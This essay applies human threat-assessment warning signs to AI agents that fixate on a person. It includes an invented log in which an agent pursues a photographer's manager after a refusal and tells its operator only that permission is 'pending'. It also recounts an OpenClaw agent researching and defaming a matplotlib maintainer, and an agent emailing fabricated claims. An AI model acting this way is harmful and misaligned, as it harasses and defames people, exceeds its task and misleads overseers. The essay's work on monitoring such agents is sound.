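# Spotting AI agents that fixate on a single person: can the warning signs used for stalkers be adapted?

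## What threat assessors look for, and what an agent leaves on record

Threat assessment means gathering and weighing information to judge whether a particular person is moving towards harming someone. Police protection units, schools, universities and employers all use it. The person at risk is called the target. Many of the people who come to assessors' attention are fixated, which in this field means that they have an intense, lasting preoccupation with an individual or a cause and pursue it to an abnormal degree. Most of them write letters, turn up uninvited, complain for years or stalk, but never attack anybody.

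Threat assessment may also be useful for AI agents, which are AI models that take actions through tools, such as sending messages, editing files or publishing web pages, over many steps. Agents now look people up, write to them and press them for things. Early in 2026, one published a hostile article about a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python plotting library, after he turned down its code. The practical question is whether the signs that assessors use for people also appear in an agent's actions early enough to be useful. Researchers can ask this without first settling whether an agent can feel obsession or resentment.

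### From the Secret Service to the Fixated Threat Assessment Centre

The US Secret Service, which guards the president, pioneered the method. According to KUNC's *Fame Through Assassination* (2011), the agency's leaders asked for research after several cases that never made the news alarmed the agents responsible for protection. Between 1992 and 1997, the psychologist Robert Fein and the Secret Service agent Bryan Vossekuil ran the Exceptional Case Study Project. It covered all 83 people they could identify who had attacked a prominent public figure in the United States since 1949, or approached one intending to attack. In 68 of the 74 incidents, the person acted alone.

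The results suggest that assassins can't be recognised by type. *Protective Intelligence and Threat Assessment Investigations* (Fein and Vossekuil, 2000) reports that the 83 people studied ranged in age from 16 to 73, almost half had attended college or graduate school, and few had ever been arrested for a violent crime. In *Some warning behaviors for targeted violence*, Meloy (2012) gives the general objection to profiles, that hundreds of thousands of people are young, male, solitary, angry and troubled but pose no risk.

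Threats were a poor guide too. None of the 43 people who attacked had threatened the target directly beforehand, and fewer than a tenth of all 83 had threatened the target or the police. Yet two-thirds had said or written something, often to family or friends or in a diary, that suggested they were considering an attack. Most had also taken several practical steps, such as finding out where the target would be, getting a weapon or studying the security. Fein and Vossekuil concluded that investigators should distinguish people who make threats from people who pose them, and should pay most attention to what people do.

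Their guide turns this into starting presumptions. If someone only shows an unusual interest in a public figure, the investigator presumes that the person is harmless and looks for facts that show otherwise. The case becomes more serious if the person acts on the interest, for instance by going to the target's home. Once the person has looked for a weapon, the investigator presumes that there is a threat and looks for facts that show there isn't.

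Britain's Fixated Threat Assessment Centre opened in 2006. It grew out of a three-year study of about twenty years of police files on people who had worried the royal family's protection officers. The Centre describes itself as the country's first joint unit of police and the National Health Service. Farnham (2026), a psychiatrist who has worked there since it opened, described its routine in a statement to the public inquiry into the Nottingham attacks of 2023. A nurse and a detective together read each letter or report of an approach and try to work out what the behaviour means, what the person wants and what state of mind they are in. Police check their databases. If the case meets the Centre's criteria, the team assigns a level of concern and may contact the person's doctor. In 2021 the Centre received about 1,500 referrals and took no further action on about a third of them.

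The American and British accounts disagree about the role of mental illness. Fein and Vossekuil found that it only rarely plays a key role in assassination, while Farnham says that most of the people referred to his unit are seriously ill. Some of the gap probably arises because people who write strange letters to the Queen are a different population from people who attack. Nobody can give an agent a psychiatric diagnosis, but the disagreement is not a serious obstacle to borrowing from this field because most of its warning signs are not symptoms.

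### Eight warning behaviours

Assessors distinguish risk factors from warning behaviours. Risk factors are features that research has linked statistically to violence across groups of people. They mostly concern a person's history, such as a ten-year-old conviction for assault, though some, such as drug use, can change. Assessors use them to place the person in a higher-risk or lower-risk group. Warning behaviours are recent changes in what the person is doing. For example, a man who used to write to a politician once a month and has written nine times this week is showing a warning behaviour, whatever his past.

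Meloy, Hoffmann and colleagues (2012) sorted these changes into eight patterns in *The role of warning behaviors in threat assessment*. They built the list from earlier research, conversations with other assessors and their own casework, and said that it still needed testing. The paper illustrates each pattern with a real case. Guldimann (2016) reprints the paper in full in *Polizeiliches Bedrohungsmanagement bei Stalking*.

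| Warning behaviour | Definition | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Pathway | Researching, planning, preparing or carrying out an attack | Leon Czolgosz bought a revolver three days before he shot President McKinley in 1901 |
| Fixation | A growing, pathological preoccupation with a person or cause | Donald Phillips sent the Las Vegas businessman Stephen Wynn dozens of increasingly angry letters demanding $50 million |
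| Identification | Seeing oneself as a warrior, as the agent of a cause or as the successor of earlier attackers | Timothy McVeigh, the Oklahoma City bomber, wrote to his sister of his wish to be the "first hero" of a new American revolution |
| Novel aggression | A first act of violence, unconnected with the plan, which may test whether the person is capable of it | A German teenager threatened two men with a tear-gas pistol four months before he attacked his old school |
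| Energy burst | More frequent or more varied activity concerning the target, even if each act is harmless | Jared Loughner spent the night before he shot Congresswoman Gabrielle Giffords going between shops, a motel and web searches about assassins |
| Leakage | Telling a third party of an intent to harm the target | A website warned that the makers of *South Park* would probably end up like a murdered film director, and listed their addresses |
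| Last resort | Words or acts showing that violence now seems the only way left | Friedrich Leibacher arranged his own cremation two days before he killed 14 people in a Swiss cantonal parliament |
| Directly communicated threat | Threatening the target or the police beforehand | A bomber in Stockholm emailed recorded threats to a news agency and the security police moments before the explosions in 2010 |

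Meloy and colleagues chose these cases knowing how each one ended, so the cases illustrate the definitions but don't show whether the warning behaviors predict outcomes. They also acknowledge that the eight behaviors differ in kind. An observer can see and date an energy burst or novel aggression, but fixation and identification are states of mind that an assessor has to infer from conduct. That inference is much more contentious for an AI agent, so definitions based on counting acts should transfer more easily than those based on states of mind.

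The table has no separate row for two familiar features of stalking cases, grievance and repeated unwanted contact. A grievance is the belief that the target has done the person some wrong. Almost all of Fein and Vossekuil's 83 subjects had a history of grievances, but Deisinger's (2021) training handout, *Summary of Proximal & Distal Warning Behaviors*, lists personal grievance among the slower, longer-term characteristics and not among the near-term signs. Repeated unwanted contact is close to being the definition of stalking, but the table includes it only indirectly, as evidence of fixation or as part of an energy burst.

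### How assessors use the signs

Assessors usually use structured professional judgement. A trained person works through a fixed list of factors, so as not to miss anything important, and then decides what they mean together in that case, rather than adding up the rows of the table. Farnham describes this method as the successor to unaided clinical opinion and to actuarial tools, which calculate risk from statistics. The best-known example in general violence work is the HCR-20, a guide with 20 items on a person's history, present condition and future management. According to Palo Alto University's *The Business of Practice*, it has no formula or cutoff score.

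A single sign can still change how a team handles a case. According to the 2012 paper, the Fixated Threat Assessment Centre treats anyone who shows a warning behaviour as a high concern until evidence points the other way. Concern is different from risk. It depends on the information the team has now, which may be very incomplete, and on the person's circumstances. For example, the team's concern about a man drops once he is in a secure prison, even if he is as inclined to violence as ever.

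Assessors settled on judgement partly because serious attacks are so rare that any list of signs will pick out far more harmless people than dangerous ones. Farnham says this makes accurate prediction for an individual impossible. Barry-Walsh, James and Mullen (2020), in *Fixated Threat Assessment Centers*, call the attempt "hopeless" and say such units instead intervene across the whole group from which attackers emerge, often by getting people into psychiatric care. Meloy points out that when a team intervenes and no attack follows, nobody can find out whether one would have happened otherwise.

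Assessors also ask a narrower question than whether a person is dangerous. Farnham's statement concerns a man whom police had referred to the Centre before he killed three people in Nottingham. Farnham thought it odd that the man had travelled a long way and asked officers to arrest him, but the man did not appear fixated, and the Centre logged the referral and took it no further. None of its criteria concerned the danger he might pose to strangers. Likewise, a check on agents that borrowed these signs might catch an agent that was hounding one person but would miss one that was deleting a company's files.

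### What an agent's log contains

Suppose a local history society sets up an agent to help with an exhibition. The log below is invented.

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| Monday 09:02 | Instruction from the society: get permission to print a 1987 photograph of the harbour |
| 09:05 | Web search for the photographer; the agent finds her email address |
| 09:11 | Email to the photographer asking for permission |
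| 14:31 | Reply from the photographer: no |
| 14:33 | Note saved to file: "She is holding up the leaflet. Find another way to reach her." |
| Tuesday 09:00 | The agent starts again and reads Monday's note |
| 09:02 | Web searches for the photographer's employer and home town |
| 09:06 | Written reasoning: "Her manager may be able to change her mind." |
| 09:08 | Email to the manager |
| 09:09 | Automatic alert: the agent is pursuing someone who has said no |
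| 09:15 | Message to the society: "Permission is still pending. I am following up." |

The society is the operator, the person or organisation that sets an agent up and is meant to supervise it. A run is one continuous execution of the agent on a task, and the agent had separate runs on Monday and Tuesday. The note is in a memory file, which one run writes and a later run reads. Without it, Tuesday's run would have started with no information about the photographer. The agent's trajectory is the ordered record of what it read, wrote, reasoned and did. The alert came from a monitor, a program or second AI model that reads trajectories and raises flags. A flag means only that a trajectory needs a closer look. A refusal is the photographer's "no" or any other sign, from her or from someone speaking for her, that the contact or the request is unwelcome.

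Someone at the society who read only the last message would find nothing wrong. *AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing the security of agents, scores the whole trajectory for a related reason. An agent can recognise an attack and still do damage, or avoid the damage without noticing the attack, and its final reply may not show which happened.

This record is easier to assemble than the evidence used to assess people. Fein and Vossekuil tell investigators to collect travel and lodging receipts, interview neighbours and distrust whatever they cannot corroborate. Meloy and colleagues warn that different agencies often hold different pieces of a case and never put them together. An agent's searches, drafts and messages can all be kept in one timestamped file. The advantage disappears if the operator keeps no logs, or if the agent acts through accounts that the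 monitor cannot see. The agent's written reasoning also needs careful interpretation, because it may leave out part of what produced the action.

It is harder to tell whether Tuesday's conduct is a warning sign. The agent looked up the photographer's employer after she had refused, which resembles the research in the pathway row, and it wrote to her manager, which adds a new channel, as in an energy burst. But a keen human assistant might have done the same and stopped there.

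### The argument for adapting the signs

The case for carrying the signs over to agents rests on four premises.

1. Among people, the signs separate harmful cases from harmless ones. In 2012 Meloy and colleagues had no evidence that their list could predict anything, and they warned against using it to change legal standards for detaining people. Research since then is more encouraging without being clean: in a survey of 257 people who had made explicit threats, Almond, Zamany and colleagues (2026), in *Warning Behaviors of Explicit Threateners*, found that three of the eight signs each roughly tripled the odds of violence, although people who stayed peaceful showed a fair number of signs as well. Strictly, the signs could fail for people and still work for agents. But their record with people is the main reason to start from this list and not from some other.

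2. Agents that harm a person show the same observable steps first. The original list concerns physical attack, whereas an agent working through messages and web pages is more likely to harm someone by pressure, exposure or damage to their reputation, so "attack" needs a new definition before anyone can look for the steps that lead to it. The steps may also be missing. Human attackers usually take weeks or months to get from the idea to the act, and that delay is what gives assessors time to notice. An agent could go from a refusal to a published accusation in minutes.

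3. A monitor can read those steps reliably from trajectories. Counting emails sent after a refusal is easy. Deciding whether a line in a memory file expresses a grievance or just describes an obstacle is not, and two careful readers of "she is holding up the leaflet" could disagree about it.

4. At realistic base rates, the flags are accurate enough, or cheap enough to check, to be worth raising. The base rate is the share of all cases in which the harm occurs, and among the ordinary errands that agents run it is presumably tiny, so most flags will be false even if the signs are good. The British Centre lives with the same problem because much of what it does, such as telling a doctor that a patient is unwell, can help a person who would never have attacked anyone. The nearest equivalent for an agent is to hold the email to the manager until somebody at the society has read it. That costs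 a few minutes each time, and whether it is worth paying depends on how many such emails the monitor stops in a day.

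## Fixation: what it means for an agent to be preoccupied with one person

Among people who go on to attack someone, fixation is usually the first of the eight warning behaviours to appear. *Extreme Overvalued Beliefs and Targeted Violence* (Meloy and Rahman, 2025) reports a frequency of 81% across 377 attackers, but adds that fixation alone doesn't predict an attack. An early sign would be useful for agents because they act quickly. But a usable definition for agents has to rely on the parts of the clinical definition that someone could observe in a log.

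### The clinical definition

In the 2012 paper that Guldimann reprints, Meloy and colleagues measure this growing, pathological preoccupation by five markers:

- increasing perseveration, which means returning to the person or cause again and again
- increasingly strident opinions
- an increasingly negative description of the person or cause
- an effect on the target's family or associates, if they know about it
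- an angry undertone

The fixated person's work or social life typically deteriorates as well. Almond and colleagues use a shorter definition, "intense preoccupation with a specific person or cause". It doesn't require the preoccupation to be growing or pathological, so a devoted fan would qualify. *Stalking risks to celebrities and public figures* (2018), a review for psychiatrists, distinguishes fans from fixated people. A fan may hope for a relationship with the celebrity, whereas a fixated person feels entitled to one, and the interest comes to dominate their life.

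According to the 2012 paper, Donald Phillips sent letters demanding $50 million from Stephen Wynn and claimed to be his half-brother. Flowers apparently from Phillips arrived at Wynn's home, addressed to Wynn's wife, and a caller told Wynn's answering service that he was dying and would kill Wynn with him. Phillips pleaded insanity at trial, but the jury found him sane. His main motive appears to have been money, with a good deal of envy behind it. So a person can be fixated on someone and also want something ordinary from them, such as money. This matters for agents because an agent that pursues someone will nearly always have a task that explains how the pursuit started.

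### Which markers a log can show

Some of the markers need only a record of acts. Others presuppose feelings or a social life.

| Marker in people | Nearest equivalent in a trajectory | What the trajectory cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Perseveration | More and more searches, messages or posts about one person; a return to that person after other work | Whether anything like preoccupation lies behind them |
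| Strident opinion | Stronger wording in successive messages and notes | Conviction |
| Negative description | "The reviewer" becomes "the obstacle", then "a hypocrite" | Dislike |
| Effect on family or associates | Messages to relatives, colleagues or an employer, and any replies | Most of the distress |
| Angry undertone | Hostile wording | Anger |
| Social or occupational deterioration | Other assigned work left undone | A social life, which the agent doesn't have |

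Perseveration transfers best to agents, because a monitor can count it. To tell whether it is increasing, the monitor also needs a baseline. Meloy, Habermeyer and Guldimann make this point about bursts of activity in *The Warning Behaviors of Anders Breivik*, their study of the man who killed 77 people in Norway in 2011. They note that an assessor can hardly identify a burst without knowing how much the person normally does. A baseline is easier to get for an agent, because the operator can give the same model a few dozen similar errands and count how often it looks people up.

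Markers based on tone are much less reliable. A model may write stridently because its instructions ask for a forceful letter, or because everyone else in the thread is shouting. Fixation can also be affectionate. John Hinckley, who shot President Reagan in 1981, was fixated on the actress Jodie Foster and wrote her a love letter an hour before he set out. According to *Stalking risks to celebrities and public figures*, about half of the people referred to Britain's Fixated Threat Assessment Centre were angrily pursuing a grievance or a similar private agenda, but another 24% believed they had, or were owed, a close relationship with the public figure. A monitor that relied on hostile language could miss many of that second group. It seems better to define fixation by where the agent directs its actions, and to treat hostile wording as possible evidence of grievance, a separate sign.

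Deterioration has a partial equivalent in agents. Breivik withdrew from his friends in the period before his attacks and told the few who remained that he had a book deal. An agent has no friends to withdraw from, but it often has other work, and if it drops nine of its ten tasks to look into one man's past, that will be visible in its log.

As a working definition, then, an agent is fixated on a person if it directs a growing part of its activity at that person, beyond what its task requires, and continues when the task changes or ends. The phrase "beyond what its task requires" replaces "pathological" and is easier to apply, but it makes the operator's instructions the standard for what is normal, which causes problems later.

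### Conduct that resembles fixation

Many errands are entirely about one person. The history society's agent in the invented log had to get one photographer's permission, so nearly everything it did concerned her. To tell which actions were necessary, a monitor needs a record of the task, and two recent security proposals provide one. In *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026), a detector receives a profile of the agent's purpose, the user's request and the ordered list of tool calls, and labels the run benign, out-of-scope, abusive or malicious. *Cross-Layer Semantic Flow Reconstruction for Attack Detection in Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a supervising model that checks actions against a list of permitted goals, resources and constraints. By default, the system writes that list once per session from the user's request and the agent's own declared plan. Relying on the agent's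 plan is a weakness here, because if the plan already includes finding out about the reviewer's past, the search will pass the check. Operators can use their own template instead, and for this purpose they probably should.

An assistant also writes often to the person it works for. According to United Nations University's *The Lobster in the Machine*, OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people connect to their messaging apps, wakes every 30 minutes by default, reads a checklist and either messages its user or confirms that nothing needs doing. That gives it 48 chances a day to message the user, who set it up to do so. A monitor should count messages to the user separately, or every personal assistant will look fixated on its user. It shouldn't discard those messages, though, because the user can also be the person harmed.

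Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, was in that position. *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026), a Bloomberg story reprinted in The Star, reports that he started using OpenClaw while snowed in at the end of January. At first it sent him a news digest at 5.30 each morning. After he gave it access to iMessage, it sent more than 500 messages to him and his wife and also spammed random contacts. The scheduled checks don't easily explain this, because at one message per check, 500 messages would take more than ten days, and Bloomberg was reporting the episode within about a week of the snow. Incoming messages can also wake OpenClaw, so replies may have set off further replies, but Boyd's account doesn't establish the cause.

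Nothing in the account suggests preoccupation with anyone. The messages were spread across Boyd, his wife and people who happened to be in his contacts. The account doesn't mention the software researching any of them or trying to get something from them. Boyd called the software dangerous rather than merely buggy, but his complaint was about security, and he responded by patching the code. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, said the project was unfinished and meant for technically skilled users. A cap on messages per hour would have stopped the nuisance without anyone having to assess a threat.

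A software loop tends to repeat itself whatever the recipient does. It will send the same text to a dead address, and if someone blocks its number, it will not look for another way to reach them. An agent that rewrites its message, finds a second email address and then contacts a colleague is adjusting to one person. That adjustment is better evidence of fixation than the number of messages, though a capable enough agent may also adjust its messages while stuck in a loop, for instance if it keeps failing to register that the task is done.

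Mass outreach causes the opposite confusion, because recipients can mistake it for devotion. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), which proposes a way of tracing agents to their owners, gives the example of a romance-scam agent that runs hundreds of conversations at once. Each victim may get tender messages every morning, but if one stops replying, little changes because the agent still has the others. The agent seriously harms individuals without fixating on any of them. A monitor would need access to all the conversations to know that, and a platform with data from only one account may not have it.

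### Measuring concentration

We can turn the definition into three shares. An outward action is anything the agent does that reaches beyond its own workspace, such as sending a message, publishing a post or searching the web. It is aimed at a person if it contacts them, looks them up, approaches somebody else about them or publishes something about them. Let *N* be the number of outward actions in the period and *n* the number aimed at the person targeted most often. The first share, *n/N*, is the crude concentration. The other two are *u/n*, where *u* is the number of those *n* actions that the task did not require, and *c/n*, where *c* is the number that came after the task had closed.

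In one invented example, a housing association's scheduling assistant has to arrange a boiler inspection with the only licensed inspector in the district, who cancels twice. Of its 40 outward actions, 36 concern her, and only two of those are unnecessary. One is a duplicate reminder, and the other is a thank-you note sent after she has confirmed the date. In a second invented example, a coding agent is trying to fix a bug in an open-source project. It takes 200 outward actions, mostly looking up documentation and uploading code, and 20 concern the volunteer who reviews its patch. Four of the 20 are part of the job: submitting the patch and answering three comments. In another four, the agent looks up the volunteer's past mistakes while the patch is under review. After he rejects the patch and closes the request, the agent takes the other 12, searching for his employer and posting about him.

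| | Scheduling assistant | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Outward actions (*N*) | 40 | 200 |
| Aimed at one person (*n/N*) | 36 (90%) | 20 (10%) |
| Of those, not required by the task (*u/n*) | 2 (6%) | 16 (80%) |
| Of those aimed at the person, after the task closed (*c/n*) | 1 (3%) | 12 (60%) |

The first share alone ranks the two agents in the wrong order. A monitor that flagged any agent directing more than half of its outward actions at one person would flag the boiler inspection and pass the coding agent. The later shares correct this because they ignore how much else the agent was doing. Dividing the unnecessary actions by all outward actions would hide the difference again, because the results are close, at 5% (2 out of 40) and 8% (16 out of 200). A busy agent could pursue someone at length and still have a low figure.

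Shares are also misleading when the counts are small. An agent whose only action concerning a person is one unnecessary search has a *u/n* of 100%. A monitor should therefore report the counts alongside the shares and ignore cases below some minimum, perhaps five unnecessary actions.

It is harder to say when a task has closed. It seems safer to date the closure from an event outside the agent, such as the operator marking the job finished or the person entitled to decide giving an answer. If a task stayed open until its goal was met, an agent could extend its own mandate indefinitely. The coding agent, for example, was told to fix a bug that is still there, so it would count as having taken no actions after closure. Standing instructions, such as "look after my inbox", never close. For those, the monitor can treat each errand as a separate task or rely on *u/n*.

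None of the shares measures damage, because a web search and a defamatory article each count as one action. In the matplotlib case, the attack on the developer was a single published piece, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue OpenClaw AI wrote and published 'hit piece' on a Python developer*.

### A journalist's agent and a debt collector's

Suppose a reporter asks an agent to find out whether a property developer has bribed councillors. The agent reads the developer's court filings, traces his companies and writes to his former employees. As the evidence comes in, its notes about him become steadily more negative. The agent is doing its job well, but it shows three signs on the clinical list: perseveration, an increasingly negative description and contact with the target's associates. Its crude concentration is close to 100%, but *u/n* stays low as long as each search serves the story.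 If the agent looks up which school the developer's daughter attends, the reporter should be able to explain why it needed to know. If it is still running searches on him a month after publication and nobody asked for a follow-up, *c/n* will rise.

A debt-collection agent is a worse problem for the definition. A lender sets it to recover £900 from one man, and it texts, phones and writes to him for weeks. He feels hounded, but the lender's instructions call for every message and the task closes only when he pays, so both of the later shares are near zero. The measure would not register this ordinary pursuit at all, though it would pick up some departures from the instructions, such as contacting his mother or continuing to write after he had paid.

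This zero is defensible as a description of the agent, since the lender asked for persistence, but it fails as a test of whether somebody is being harmed. An agent would also score zero if a man ordered it to message his former wife forty times a day. Fixation as defined here can reveal an agent that has drifted from its task towards a person, but not one whose operator made the pursuit part of the task. Detecting that requires looking at the agent's instructions and at how the target responds.

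### Bing and Kevin Roose

The best-known case of apparent machine infatuation predates agents of this kind. In February 2023, Roose, a technology columnist at the *New York Times*, published *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, which described a long exchange with Microsoft's new search engine chatbot, which he called Sydney. After he talked to it about psychology and asked about its inner desires, the chatbot declared that it loved him. According to the passage quoted in Mind Matters' *Love at First Click?* (2023), it kept returning to the subject for much of the next hour, however he tried to change it. When he said that he was happily married, it replied that he wasn't, and that he and his wife had just had a boring Valentine's Day dinner. Roose used the terms "fixated" and "obsessive stalker" to describe its behavior.

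Within the conversation, the chatbot showed some signs of fixation on Roose. Its attention to him isn't evidence, because a chatbot talking to one user can only address that user. But Roose had not asked for its declarations, and it disregarded his changes of subject, each of which in effect ended the previous task. Still, everything it did was a reply to something he had typed. It did not write to him the next day or look for his wife's email address, and it could not have resumed the pursuit by itself because, as *Bing Unbound* mentions, it was unable to recall past conversations. The conversation lasted two hours, whereas clinicians who study stalking often use two weeks as the point beyond which unwanted pursuit is likely to last for months. It was an intense episode of perseveration that the chatbot had no means of continuing, and the same exchange would be more worrying from an agent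 with a memory file and a messaging account.

McGregor (2023), in *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv*, interprets the exchange as improvised theatre in which the chatbot followed Roose's lead. This explains how the romance began better than why it continued, since a partner who follows your lead should also follow when you change the topic. The romance may have continued partly because a chatbot's replies depend on the whole conversation so far, which by then was full of declarations of love.

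A later episode shows one clinical marker without another. In an excerpt published by Longreads, Roose says readers sent him screenshots of chatbots giving oddly hostile answers when his name came up. A version of Llama 3, a Meta model with no connection to Bing, answered a user's question about him with several bitter paragraphs ending "I hate Kevin Roose." Unrelated systems had described the same man very negatively. But they did so when users asked, and the excerpt describes no attempt by any of them to find or contact him, so the episode doesn't meet the working definition of fixation.

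### Does the word attribute a mind to a program?

Many people will object to the term "fixation". The web developer Bjarnason argues that when a chatbot "says" it hates Roose, this means only that hostile remarks are the most common response to his name on the internet. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* describes Sydney as a model playing a toxic personality, which also leaves no one there to be preoccupied. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, similarly calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures important issues. "Fixation" is more exposed to this criticism than "rogue" because it comes from psychiatry. Meloy and Rahman trace it to one of three causes, each of which presupposes a believer: an obsession, a delusion, or what they call an extreme overvalued belief, meaning a conviction that a person shares with some group, relishes, and defends more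 and more rigidly.

The definition used here covers only conduct: where the agent's actions went, whether the task called for them and whether they stopped. People who think agents are elaborate text predictors and people who think they have desires could fill in the table above and get the same numbers. Moody himself, describing agents that pressed one another to sacrifice their own tasks for the group, concedes that it is hard to see what other words would work. Anyone who still dislikes "fixation" can say "unrequired concentration on one person", which is longer but means the same thing.

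However, if fixation is defined as conduct, it can't explain that conduct. Saying that an agent keeps writing to a woman because it is fixated on her would only repeat that it keeps writing to her. An assessor who decides that a man is deluded has learned something about what might help him, but an operator who sees a high *u/n* still has to find out whether the cause was an instruction, a note in a memory file or a fault in the code. Using the same word also doesn't make the human statistics apply to agents. The 81% figure concerns people whom researchers judged to be pathologically preoccupied, and it doesn't measure how often agents that harm someone first show a high *u/n*.

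A definition based on conduct also misses a preoccupation that continues after the visible conduct stops. Friedrich Leibacher, who attacked a Swiss parliament, had bombarded officials with complaints for years. According to the case history in the 2012 paper, he almost stopped writing to them after they rejected his complaint four months before the attack, and began looking for other ways to get what he saw as justice. A count of his letters would have fallen just as he became most dangerous, but an assessor who believed he was still fixated would have had a reason to keep watching him. With an agent, a sudden drop in the count may mean that it has moved on to other work, or that it has started using an account the monitor can't see.

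## Grievance: when an agent's record says a person has wronged it

An agent's searches and messages show whom it is dealing with, and its notes, drafts and posts sometimes contain accusations against that person. Accusations are harder to measure than fixation, but they may be more urgent, because an agent that has drafted one already has something to publish.

### What counts as a grievance narrative

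Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *From a Word-Level Dictionary to Sentence-Level Semantics*, ask their raters to mark as grievance any perceived wrong, injustice or unfair treatment. That is too broad for an agent's log, where "the server rejected my upload for no reason" would qualify. A narrower pattern is more useful. A grievance narrative, as the term is used here, has four elements:

- a named wrongdoer
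- an injury to the agent, its operator or a cause
- a motive that the text assigns to the wrongdoer
- a claim that acting against the wrongdoer is justified

The examples below are invented.

| Type of text | Example | Elements |
|---|---|---|
| Bug report | "The archive's order form adds the delivery fee twice." | Injury |
| Complaint | "Ms Hale agreed to £40 and billed us £90. Please correct the invoice." | Wrongdoer, injury |
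| Fair criticism | "Ms Hale has billed three societies for more than she agreed. She should publish her prices." | Wrongdoer, injury |
| Grievance narrative | "Ms Hale overcharged us because she despises small societies. People should find out what she is like." | All four |

The last two elements are the most useful for telling a grievance from a complaint. A complaint also includes a request for a response, but the request is for the problem to be fixed, usually by someone entitled to fix it. By this test, the note in the history society's log ("She is holding up the leaflet") isn't a grievance, because it includes a wrongdoer and an injury but no motive.

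Some grievance narratives are true. A tenant whose landlord evicted her a week after she reported damp may reasonably write that he did it out of spite and that other tenants should know. The four elements describe a narrative's form, so they don't show whether it is accurate. It helps if a monitor also checks whether anything in the log supports the motive the agent attributes to the person.

It also matters whose accusation it is. If the tenant asks an agent to draft her letter, the grievance is hers. An agent may also circulate an accusation that nobody with knowledge of the facts has made. In one experiment in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a researcher impersonated an agent's owner and made up claims about a named person, and the agent emailed the claims to its whole mailing list.

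### Rathbun and Shambaugh

The matplotlib attack is the best-documented of the few known examples. In November 2026, the researcher Matias (2026) was still asking on social media whether anyone was collecting examples of agents used for harassment, and he linked to this case.

The agent was an OpenClaw installation that went by the name MJ Rathbun. On 10 February 2026 it submitted a change to matplotlib that replaced a slow function with faster ones. The same day, it described the work in a blog post, *First Open Source Contribution* (Rathbun, 2026), which is useful as a baseline. The agent had first used a script to replace all 52 uses of the function, and the project's automatic tests failed almost at once. It then reduced the change to nine replacements, which passed. In the post, the agent calls its first attempt a "blind replacement" and blames no person. The first of the next steps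 it lists is to wait for the maintainers' review.

Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026), the first of his four posts about the case, describes this as routine. Coding agents had been flooding the project with poor submissions, and its policy required a human who could show that they understood the change. When he closed the request, he wrote that the issue was meant for human contributors. He later added in a reply on the request that the project keeps some easy problems for people learning to contribute.

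The agent then looked up Shambaugh's contribution history and searched the web for personal information about him. It wrote and published an article of about 1,100 words titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". In it, the agent called him a hypocrite because he had once had a 25% speedup accepted but had now rejected one of 36%. It also claimed that its code had threatened him and that he was protecting his "little fiefdom". Shambaugh says the article also presented invented details as fact. The agent linked to the article on the closed request, in a comment that ends "Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

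A second post, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), has a section headed "Counterattack" and prints some of the commands the agent had run, two of them under the label "Research the target". It omits the failed first attempt, which was the main subject of the previous day's post. The list of next steps now includes checking whether "Scott responds or doubles down" and documenting future incidents to build a case for the rights of AI contributors.

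In a third post, quoted by the blogger DeepakNess, the agent said it was de-escalating, would apologise on the pull request and would read projects' policies before contributing, but the original attack stayed online.

Shambaugh later reconstructed the timing from the agent's public activity on GitHub, the site that hosts the code. He reports in the third part of the series on The Shamblog that the agent worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. It published the attack eight hours in. It also submitted the code during this period, so at most eight hours passed between the submission and the attack on the reviewer. In its second post, the agent said the gap was two hours.

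### When a monitor could have seen it

Part of the attack was fair. Shambaugh closed the request because of who had submitted it, without assessing the code, and people can reasonably disagree about whether projects should do that. An article arguing that matplotlib should judge code on merit would have been fair criticism, even if it named him. The attack became unfair when the agent claimed he had acted because he felt threatened. Nothing in the agent's posts supports that claim, and his closing comment had given it a different explanation.

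| Element | How it appears in the posts | Earliest likely trace in a full log |
|---|---|---|
| Named wrongdoer | Shambaugh's name in the title of the attack | Searches for his contributions after he closed the request |
| Injury | The project turned away a 36% speedup because an AI had written it | First draft of the attack |
| Motive | Insecurity, ego, fear of being replaced | First draft of the attack |
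| Justified response | "Fight back" and "Don't accept discrimination quietly" | Implied in the attack, explicit only in the second post |

The right-hand column is partly a reconstruction. The agent's written reasoning isn't public, and it may have contained the motive before any draft did. The label "Research the target" comes from a post written afterwards, so the agent may not have labelled the searches that way when it ran them.

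The searches alone were weak evidence, because a contributor who has just had code rejected might sensibly look at what the reviewer usually accepts. Flagging them would have caught a lot of innocent curiosity. But a monitor that waited for all four elements in explicit form would have raised its flag after the article was public. The practical time to intervene was between the draft and the upload. The draft named a person who had just refused the agent something and gave him a discreditable motive that nothing in the log supported, and the next command would publish it. Holding that one upload for a human to read would have been enough. The interval may have been only seconds, so the monitor would have to be able to block the command, since an alert read the next morning would have come too late.

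It is doubtful that this was also fixation. It looked like fixation for a few hours, when the agent kept searching for Shambaugh and writing about him after the task had closed. But the agent apologised within the same stretch of activity, attacked nobody else, and went on submitting code to other projects. Someone preoccupied with Shambaugh would not usually drop him within three days. The agent may have stopped only because its operator told it to, as the next part of the story suggests, but a fixated person rarely gives up after one mild remark. The case is better described as a grievance narrative that led very quickly to a single burst of hostile publication. That pattern is a problem for using fixation as an early warning.

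### The operator and the personality file

About six days after the attack, the agent's operator came forward anonymously in a statement that Shambaugh reproduces in the fourth part of the series on The Shamblog. The operator called the project a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. The operator switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing, as The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open source developer* also reports.

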